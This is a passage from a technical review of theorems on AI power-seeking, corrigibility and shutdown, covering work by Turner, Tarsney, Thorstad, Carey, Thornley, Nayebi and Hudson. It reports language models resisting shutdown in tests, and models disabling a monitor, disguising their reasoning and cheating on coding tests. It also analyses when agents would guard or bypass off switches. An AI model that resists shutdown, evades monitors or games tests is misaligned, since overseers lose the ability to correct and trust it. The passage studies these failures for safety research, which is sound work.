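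Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers try to choose good rewards. But they suspect that rewards that don't encourage bad power-seeking may be hard to specify. The count is still a default for someone who knows nothing about the goal, but anyone who knows how the developers trained the robot should use that knowledge instead.

The optimal action can also differ from the one that seeks POWER. In an environment that Turner and colleagues built to show this, going north leads to a state with access to three end states, and going northeast leads more directly to two of the same three. North has the greater POWER, ¾ against ⅔, but it is optimal with probability only ⅓, because two times out of three the best end state is one that the robot can reach faster by going northeast. The same thing happens on a one-way street with five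 stops. Staying at the first stop would keep all five available, but a far-sighted agent will drive on in four cases out of five, because using one option often means giving up others.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Its theorem covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. Let $A$ be a small set of outcomes and $B$ a larger one. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if there is a single permutation that turns every parameter that makes $A$ more likely than $B$ into one that makes $B$ more likely than $A$. If $n$ permutations do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then in every orbit (the set of all permuted versions of a parameter) the parameters that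 favour $B$ outnumber those that favour $A$ by at least $n$ to 1.

The kitchen robot example shows why. Off has reward 4 in 6 of the orders. In each of these, swapping Off's reward with that of coffee, tea or washing up gives an order in which the robot leaves. The swaps produce 18 different orders, so the robot leaves in three times as many orders as it chooses Off. The 2021 theorem guarantees only that it leaves in "at least as many".

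The argument doesn't require the robot to choose well. A robot that always goes to the *worst* end state switches off in the 6 orders where Off has reward 1 and leaves in the other 18. A robot that picks an end state at random leaves three times out of four, whatever the rewards are. The theorem fails for a robot that presses the switch regardless of its parameter, because no permutation changes what it does.

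A retargetable procedure's tendencies depend on what it can be retargeted over. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge the player has five actions, and Turner and Tadepalli imagine a position in which every action except climbing down a ladder is fatal. An agent that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward can be retargeted among actions. It favours the four fatal actions by at least 4 to 1, so it usually dies. An agent that chooses actions based on where it will be much later can be retargeted among final outcomes. Most of those require it to be alive, so it usually climbs down, which resembles self-preservation.

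Turner and Tadepalli also use the game to connect retargetability with ability. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it collect anything outside. The first room contains only a key, but a better explorer that can reach three more rooms could also collect a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. They speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method is one that developers can apply to many tasks. If so, sufficiently advanced training would tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

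The flexibility that makes a method retargetable also lets its developers aim it at something harmless. The theorem counts all settings of the parameter, including the many that no developer would choose. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the result is no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests, and that it doesn't apply if the AI's decisions are not retargetable.

### Turner's later verdict

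Turner has since described the first result as correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects to the bridging premise, partly because the theorem describes policies that are optimal for a reward function, which training in complicated environments rarely produces. He also now thinks it was a mistake to treat the reward function as the trained system's goal. A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli explains that reward supplies the gradients that modify a neural network during training, but this doesn't ensure that the network will try to obtain reward in new situations. A system trained on a reward function that favours staying on might therefore have no particular tendency to stay on, and a system trained on one that doesn't favour it might equally have that tendency.

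Turner and colleagues had already given a fair answer to the first part, which is that the whole field is trying to move learned policies closer to optimality. The 2022 theorem makes this part even less pressing. The second part is more serious because a better optimizer does not fix it. If the reward function isn't the agent's goal, a count of reward functions is not a count of goals. Turner thinks this criticism applies less to the 2022 paper, since its parameter can be any input to a training procedure. But that paper's argument still depends on different rewards instilling different goals in the trained agent, a step it labels as speculation.

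### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney asks how far the argument can go without rewards or a training process. To his two conditions on a random utility function he adds a third, that the function almost never gives every outcome the same utility, since an agent indifferent to everything has no goals. He then considers rankings of the situations an agent could put itself in, and defines three ways in which such a ranking can be instrumentally convergent. Offered a choice between two situations, a random agent might be

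- at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one (*weak* convergence),
- more likely to choose it (*strict* convergence), or
- certain to choose it, apart from cases with probability zero (*absolute* convergence).

Each has to hold for every distribution that meets his conditions.

Tarsney treats an agent's power as the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. There are several reasonable ways to define when one range is wider than another, and they give results of different strength.

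| What the more powerful situation offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and some more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | Strict |

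The top row extends the principle that more options are never worse to choices involving chance. Because Tarsney's conditions rule out no utility function in advance, some agents strictly gain from the extra lotteries. In the second row, every agent with a goal gains, because whatever lottery it would have chosen, it can now move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to benefiting every such agent, because they help with whatever the agent is trying to do.

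Relabelling makes the claim broader and weaker. Suppose going up gives outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and outcome 3 with probability 1/6, while going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery plus a second lottery. Yet an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, an agent with the opposite preference goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The second lottery doesn't change which way either agent goes.

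The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that defining power as something like a cost-free ability to pursue one's ends makes power useful by definition, and its usefulness therefore uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary but thinks they still have consequences. If an agent strictly prefers the more powerful situation, it will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there. The results also cover more specific goals, such as survival and gaining information. An agent that no longer exists can bring about only one lottery, and if it had survived, it could have brought about roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. But real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, and then neither of the first two rankings applies.

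### Why power cannot rank every option

Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of situations if a random agent has to tend towards whatever the measure ranks higher. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four, he compares two powers, here called *veto* and *promote*. Veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving a probability of 1/3 for each of the rest. Promote lets it raise one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

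An agent with utility 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth is easy to please. Veto removes the bad outcome and gives this agent an expected utility of 1, while promote gives it 5/6. An agent with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the others is hard to please, and it gets 1/3 from veto and 1/2 from promote. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions that produce almost entirely the first type of agent and others that produce almost entirely the second, so neither veto nor promote ranks higher under all of them.

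Permutation counting doesn't help here. Shuffling the utilities of an easily pleased agent only changes which outcome it wants to avoid, so its entire orbit prefers veto, while the other agent's entire orbit prefers promote. Predicting which power an unknown AI system would seek requires knowing roughly what its goals are like, and those goals depend on how its developers made it.

One exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which is at least as good as any other situation for every expected-utility maximizer. No real agent could have it, but *nearly* absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It would be relatively uninformative about AI systems in a world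 like the present one, where even the most powerful cannot hope for total control and pursuing power is risky and closes off some pleasant alternatives. The theorem does not show which of these situations future AI systems will face.

Even then, the agent can gain power without others losing any. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney expects this to be the case that matters, but leaves proving a theorem about it to others.

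### Thorstad's case that the theorems fall short

The case for catastrophic risk, which Carlsmith has laid out premise by premise, would need a stronger claim, which Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. Under this claim, many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad gives three reasons why the 2021 theorem doesn't establish this.

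The result about avoiding shutdown addresses the wrong premise of the risk argument. Avoiding shutdown matters to that argument mostly as an answer to people who say they could just switch a dangerous system off, and that exchange presupposes a system already trying to do something dangerous. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others. Thorstad adds, following Gallow, that disempowering humanity might close options as well as open them, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

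The best reply is that people operate the off switch, so an agent that would do better by staying on has some reason to weaken their control over it, whatever else it wants. This makes the step plausible, but it doesn't show how far such an agent would go. Hiding a spare battery, for example, would weaken people's control but wouldn't be a catastrophe. The reply also holds only if people and the agent are in conflict, which is the condition the pizza example isolates.

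Thorstad's second reason is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the kitchen example, replacing Off with five such states makes eight end states in all, and a far-sighted robot with a random ranking goes to Dreamland five times out of eight. If agents really would do this, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But a sophisticated agent might see that counting sheep in five ways is much the same as being off, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what it would do.

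A defender should accept the second alternative and count only differences that an agent's goals are likely to be about. Futures in which the robot stays on differ in how much coffee, money or scientific knowledge they contain, and many possible goals are about such things, whereas hardly any are about which sheep came first. This seems right, but it makes the word "most" depend on a judgement about which states count as different, and that judgement doesn't come from the mathematics. For example, splitting "making tea" into green tea and black tea lowers the share of rankings that favour shutdown from 1/4 to 1/5, although the robot's actual options haven't changed.

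His third reason is that permutations have no influence on behaviour. An agent acts on the values it has, whatever most rearrangements of those values would recommend. Thorstad uses his own values to answer the objection that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other permutations. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but given his upbringing he was never likely to end up with the swapped values. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations would favour a crime, but he is no more dangerous than before.

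This is his strongest point, and it agrees with the calculation for the kitchen robot, where a modest amount of influence over the rewards reversed the result. The best answer is to defend a weaker claim. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about, so a defender doesn't need "most" and can argue only that developers can't be confident, before they deploy a system, that they have removed the tendency. This argument rests on two further premises that no power-seeking theorem proves: the *orthogonality thesis*, that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and the claim that it is hard to give a system the intended goals or to confirm that it has them.

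Thorstad doubts the second premise. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do while pursuing a goal over a long period. Such a system could know that people would object to an action and take it anyway.

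### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much information developers need to shape a system's goals well. In its model, a reward function $r^*$ represents the designer's true preferences and gives every outcome a reward between −1 and 1. The agent doesn't know $r^*$ and maximizes a proxy $\hat{r}$ instead. Both functions are *consequentialist*, meaning that they depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about.

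Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two levels of expected reward. The first, $V_0$, is the best that uninformed behaviour can achieve. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, $\bar{V}$, is the best expected reward from optimizing a randomly chosen objective. A highly capable robot with such an objective would rearrange the world to suit it, which would probably be terrible for everyone, so they take $\bar{V}$ to be close to 0 and far below $V_0$. They call performance catastrophic if it is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two, which means that the danger in this model comes from competence rather than incompetence.

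The theorem is that an agent can stay above the threshold only if

$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2)\right).$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true preferences. On the right, $d_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, $\text{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the reward that goes with $\bar{V}$. In typical cases this factor grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The fraction in front is there because any particular outcome may turn out to be impossible. The term $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the average probability that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried. If this probability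 is tiny for every outcome, the designer has to describe a very long list of fallbacks.

The bound may be modest or prohibitive, depending on numbers that nobody has measured. If $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2 = 0.001$, the second factor is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome also has a one-in-a-billion chance, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not much by the standards of AI training. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

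The assumptions are also strong. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the agent then optimizes it with full knowledge of its environment. The set of attainable outcome distributions doesn't depend on which outcomes are good. Most importantly, the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible tells you nothing about the others. Human preferences about different outcomes are related, so someone who knows that people object to a blackout in one city can guess how they feel about a blackout in another.

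A second version of the theorem sorts outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of fallbacks could stay just as large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. Thorstad's disagreement would concern those kinds of generalization, because they are what he is optimistic about in language models.

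They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy combined with some limit on how hard the agent optimizes it does better than $V_0$. They suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it acts, which is outside the model. They also note that developers usually deploy AI systems with frozen parameters, and that such systems are not explicitly optimizing an objective once deployed.

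The agent in the model does harm because the best outcome by its own measure is bad by ours. The proof does not depend on whether the agent seeks power, for example by gathering resources or resisting shutdown. The paper therefore supports the conclusion that people draw from instrumental convergence, but not instrumental convergence itself.

### What each theorem keeps and loses

| Theorem | Keeps from the informal argument | Loses |
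|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, optimal policies | For most permutations of any goal, a far-sighted agent does better by avoiding shutdown | Trained systems, which are rarely optimal and may not pursue reward; harm to people |
| Turner and Tadepalli, retargetability | The tendency towards larger sets of outcomes, even in agents that choose badly | The settings that developers would actually choose; harm to people |
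| Tarsney, convergence | Power is useful for goals of any content, and agents will take some risks to get it | Most choices that involve trade-offs; goals that training has shaped |
| Tarsney, incompleteness | The attraction of nearly absolute power | A single scale of power that predicts every choice |
| Marklund and colleagues, information bound | A very capable agent with a slightly wrong objective can do enormous harm | Power as the means; preferences that generalize; objectives that people correct along the way |

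## Theorems about corrigibility and shutdown

People can correct an agent's flawed objective only if the agent lets them. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, proposed building AI systems that allow such correction. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes the aim as systems that "reliably want to help and cooperate with their programmers". That disposition is broad, and most of the theorems cover only what an agent does about its off switch.

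### Two lists of requirements

The 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues is the usual starting point. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates its requirements as five:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
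5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

Soares and colleagues also gave a broader list of requirements, set out in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). On that list, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. A robot could meet all five requirements about the button while lying to its owners about everything else. The difference is easy to lose in summaries. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, once objected to a list of the 2015 requirements for omitting the one about manipulation and deception.

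Soares and colleagues examined *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. When someone presses the shutdown button, the agent starts to value shutting down and also receives compensating utility, which makes a press exactly as good for the agent, in expectation, as no press.

Suppose a kitchen robot expects a utility of 10 from continuing its work. The proposal adds enough utility to shutdown to make it worth 10 as well, so the robot has no reason to prevent the button from being pressed or to press it itself. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire comes loose and fixing it would lower the robot's utility by 0.1, the robot leaves it loose. If using the button's battery in the coffee grinder would raise its utility by 0.1, it takes the battery. And if a helper robot that ignores shutdown commands takes slightly less effort to build than one that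 obeys them, it builds the one that ignores them. The proposal therefore fails the fourth requirement, and it meets the second only when tampering with the button brings no side benefit.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a positive reason for a robot to keep its off switch. Their robot tries to maximize the human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It is considering an action worth an unknown amount $U$ to the human, and it has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

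Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +2 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0. If the robot waits, a human who always chooses correctly allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The robot gains 0.6 by leaving its off switch in place.

Their first theorem generalizes this. If the human chooses rationally, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best move is

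$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}.$$

In the example, this is the smaller of 1.6 and 0.6. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision works like free information about whether $U$ is positive. A switch triggered by lightning would give the robot no such reason to wait, because lightning doesn't strike more often when the action is bad.

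Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whichever kind of action it is, waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 2 \times (1-e) - 0.2 \times 3 \times e = 1.6 - 2.2e.$$

This falls below 1.0 once $e$ exceeds about 0.27, and the robot then does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also consider people who err mostly when little is at stake. In one version of their model, the human wrongly blocks the +2 action about 12% of the time and wrongly allows the −3 action about 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 1.38, so the robot still waits.

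The robot tolerates less human error as it learns. If it becomes 98% sure that the action is worth +2, acting is worth 1.9 and waiting is worth 1.96 − 2.02$e$, so an error rate of 3% is enough to make it bypass the switch. If it is certain, any chance of error is enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have private information. The robot can then have reason to avoid shutdown even when the human is rational, because the human may lack facts that the robot has.

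In all these versions, the robot treats the human as a source of evidence and keeps the off switch only while that evidence is useful. This is cooperative, and in a sense closer to the broad disposition than obedience is. Bypassing an unreliable human serves the human's interests if the robot's beliefs are right, but people want an off switch mainly in case those beliefs are wrong.

### A sign error

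Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built small games in which the robot's beliefs are wrong. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1 a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$.

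The faulty robot still treats the human's orders as evidence about $\theta$, but no order can change its decision, because it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1. Those cases lower the human's expected payoff by 2.5, while all the others together raise it by at most 1.45, so the expected payoff is negative.

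Carey then adds a shutdown button and a series of patches.

| Change to the game | What the faulty robot does | What the human can expect |
|---|---|---|
| A button, which the robot obeys if it sees reason to | Ignores it | A loss |
| Hard-coded obedience to the button | Shuts down | A gain of at least 0.9 |
| The same, with a route around the button | Takes the route | A loss |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | Nothing |
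| Utility indifference, if the route costs a little | Shuts down | A gain of at least 0.9 |
| Utility indifference, if the route pays a little | Takes the route | A loss |

This is all consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are correct. A defender could reply that the robot should also be uncertain about whether its reward function contains mistakes. Carey answers that it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, so programmers would have to use approximations, which can have bugs of their own. He would rather have a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small verified module than one that depends on the robot's entire model of human preferences. The second row of the table supports him, but only as long as the robot can't find a way around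 the module.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks which agents would leave a shutdown button alone, whatever they value. The agents must meet four of the five requirements about the button, but not the one about agents they build.

In one example, someone will press an agent's button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent guards it, and 0.9 if the agent tries to get it pressed. The first theorem has six conditions. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better prospect. It is indifferent to shifts of probability between prospects it ranks equally. It plans by working backwards from what it would do later. It cares whether it has interfered with the button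 only because of the results.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers its prospects if the button isn't pressed will reliably guard the button, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause a press. For example, if the robot values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 2, guarding the button is worth 9.2, leaving it alone is worth 6, and causing a press is worth 2.8.

The agent must therefore lack a preference between the two prospects. The second theorem concerns how rarely an agent with *complete* preferences meets this condition. For any two options, such an agent either prefers one or is indifferent, and the slightest improvement to either option ends the indifference. For example, if a robot is indifferent between stopping now and working another hour, offering it slightly better coffee beans to work with will make it prefer to continue, and it will then guard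 the button. In a comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley agreed that the behaviour people want from a shutdownable agent implies incomplete preferences, and said that his second theorem was meant to make a similar point.

The third theorem states that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it values future reward, the more it will give up to influence the shutdown button. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step while it is on, and guarding the button now would remove a 50% chance of immediate shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future reward is worth 9, so it will give up as much as 4.5 to guard the button. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future reward is worth 99, and it will give up as much as 49.5. This is a problem because developers want agents patient enough to carry out long projects.

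Thorstad accepts the first theorem but denies that it describes the situation people worry about, since nobody in the model has asked the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to stop gives an agent reason to believe that carrying on could be disastrous. It also makes guarding the button an act of defiance, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to that, so it violates the sixth condition.

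Thorstad is right that the theorem does not show that real systems will care so little about people's wishes. Some tests also suggest that requests matter. He reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the next step would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. But the argument from belief repeats the off-switch argument, and Carey's faulty robot also updates on what people tell it. The argument from respect works only if training gave the agent the right attitude, and the button is meant to protect against training that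 failed to do so.

Krakovna and Kramár (2023) try to connect training to shutdown with a theorem. It applies the permutation argument about power to a far-sighted agent that faces a new situation after training, and it assumes that training is equally likely to instil any reward function that fits the training data. Shutdown is then unlikely if the agent can reach enough states other than Off. Thorstad objects, as he does to the earlier permutation counts, that training makes some reward functions much more likely than others. For example, a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino garden snake, even if it has never seen one.

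### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley avoids the problem by giving up completeness. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* (complete courses of events) of the same length. If two runs both end at five o'clock, such a robot prefers the one with more coffee. It has no preference between a run that ends at five and a run that ends at six, and adding coffee to either run doesn't create a preference. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

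Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds where they could collect coins and press a button that delays shutdown. They scored *neutrality* by how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the possible run lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 bit and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. They scored *usefulness* by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

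Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss. If a short run yields at most 1 coin and a long run yields 100, a neutral agent still chooses the short run half the time. It averages 50.5 coins but gets a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The loss is hard to avoid, because an agent that will go out of its way for a longer run has a reason to guard its button. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, raises a different problem. An agent that compares trajectories length by length treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain, so it may not behave as it should after the command.

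Another option is to rank obedience above everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a human. One requirement is that blocking shutdown must be worse than some other available move whenever the human wants shutdown. If no amount of task reward can outweigh obedience, an agent will never block shutdown for the sake of its task.

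### Five utilities in order of priority

Aran Nayebi develops this idea in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. He first proves that no agent maximizing a single stream of reward can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. These environments contain an off action worth 0, an action that replaces all later rewards with a very high constant, and catastrophes that the reward function mistakenly scores as good. He then gives the agent five utilities, which he calls *heads*, in order of priority:

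1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing whether the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every statement the agent makes is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for actions that are hard to reverse.
5. The task: ordinary usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five heads, with weights far enough apart that lower heads can't outweigh higher ones. With weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and $B = 1$, the agent loses 20 points on the first head if it fails to wait. Truthfulness, caution and the task could together add at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points, so the agent waits.

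Theorem 1 covers a single round of the off-switch game in which both sides may have private information. It shows that every optimal agent of this kind waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, minimizes irreversible effects and, within those limits, does its task as well as possible. This holds no matter how often the human errs. If the earlier action is worth +2 or −3 and the human errs half the time, Hadfield-Menell's robot would bypass the switch, whereas Nayebi's would wait.

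Much of this conclusion is assumed in the set-up. The agent waits because waiting earns the most heavily weighted reward. The human's decision then takes effect automatically under the rules of the game, so the agent has no opportunity to disobey. The theorem does show that the weights are sufficient, and the heads for truthfulness and caution cover more of the broad disposition than a button does. But the truthfulness head checks each statement separately, so an agent could still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell.

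Obeying a poor overseer can also lose value. In the example, waiting for the human who errs half the time is worth 0.5, while acting is worth 1.0. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, meaning that an agent can have either without the other. To get both, he borrows two conditions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), which counts a shutdown problem as solved if the human's expected utility is not negative. *Vigilance* means the human switches the agent off whenever, given her information, acting looks worse than stopping. *Caution*, in this second sense, means shutting down at the start is not harmful on average.

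Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds, to agents that create other agents, and to heads that the agent has learned imperfectly. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies, or does something irreversible. The bound is proportional to the error in the learned rewards and in the agent's planning.

The theorem's assumptions can hold only for extremely short-sighted agents. It requires three safety margins, calculated from the gaps between the weights, to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B$ times the fifth. Let $m$ be the smallest margin. By the definitions of the margins, the first weight must be at least $2m$ and each of the next three at least $m$, so $B_{\max}$ is more than $5m$. The condition can therefore hold only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/11, which means a reward one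 step away counts for less than 1/11 of its value. Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps for more patient agents, but larger weights also increase $B_{\max}$, so the limit remains. Thornley's third theorem places the difficulty with patient agents, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

The bound on failure also grows by a factor of more than 11 with each round, so over ten rounds it multiplies the error by over 2 billion. The part of the theorem about benefit to people is weaker still, because its condition can be met only if the agent achieves the maximum possible task utility in every safe history and makes no errors. The single-round version, Theorem 2, does not have these problems.

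The abstract of the workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* calls the framework the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. Nayebi says the remaining problem is ordinary machine learning, which means learning the heads accurately, with good data coverage and generalization. For current language models, he suggests estimating deference from the probability of a token that ends the output, and truthfulness from tests of factual accuracy. But his theorem needs more accuracy than machine learning ordinarily provides, because it assumes a limit on the error in *every* possible history. The abstract mentions only mean-squared error, which is an average. A learned head can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a rare emergency, when obedience matters most.

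### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson gives a way to change almost any goal so that the agent accepts updates, including shutdown. He calls a goal *corrigible* if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels never took effect. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by avoiding an update.

The transformation has three steps. First, the agent gets a free option to refuse any update, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing updates in other ways. Second, each action gets a score equal to the total reward predicted for it under the original goal if the agent refused updates, whether or not it does refuse. Third, accepting updates adds a small bonus to the score. The agent maximizes only this immediate score, so long-term planning enters through the predicted reward.

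Suppose a robot has to cross a tile to reach its target. The tile triggers a shutdown request half the time, but a detour leads to a button that disables it. With a bonus of 0.1, the values might be as follows.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the tile first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
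| Disable the tile first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown if the request comes. Hudson's main theorem is that the transformation works for every goal that places no value on which goal the agent has. The theorem also establishes that, until the first update request, the agent pursues its original goal as well as it did before the transformation. This second part assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. Unlike the off-switch game, the transformation doesn't require the robot to be trying to satisfy human preferences.

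The transformed goal doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates if the agent loses nothing by doing so, so developers have to make sure that it always loses something by interfering with the channel. An extension covers agents that build other agents, but it assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible ones. Hudson also warns that an agent can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

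He tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they were instructed to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

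However, they still tried to cheat 92% of the time. This fits the definition, which requires the agent to pursue its original goal and not resist being stopped. An assistant that "reliably wants to help" would have said that the tests were impossible to pass honestly. The transformed goal also gives an agent no reason to repair a broken update channel, which is a requirement on the broader 2015 list.

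### An AI system that wants to be switched off

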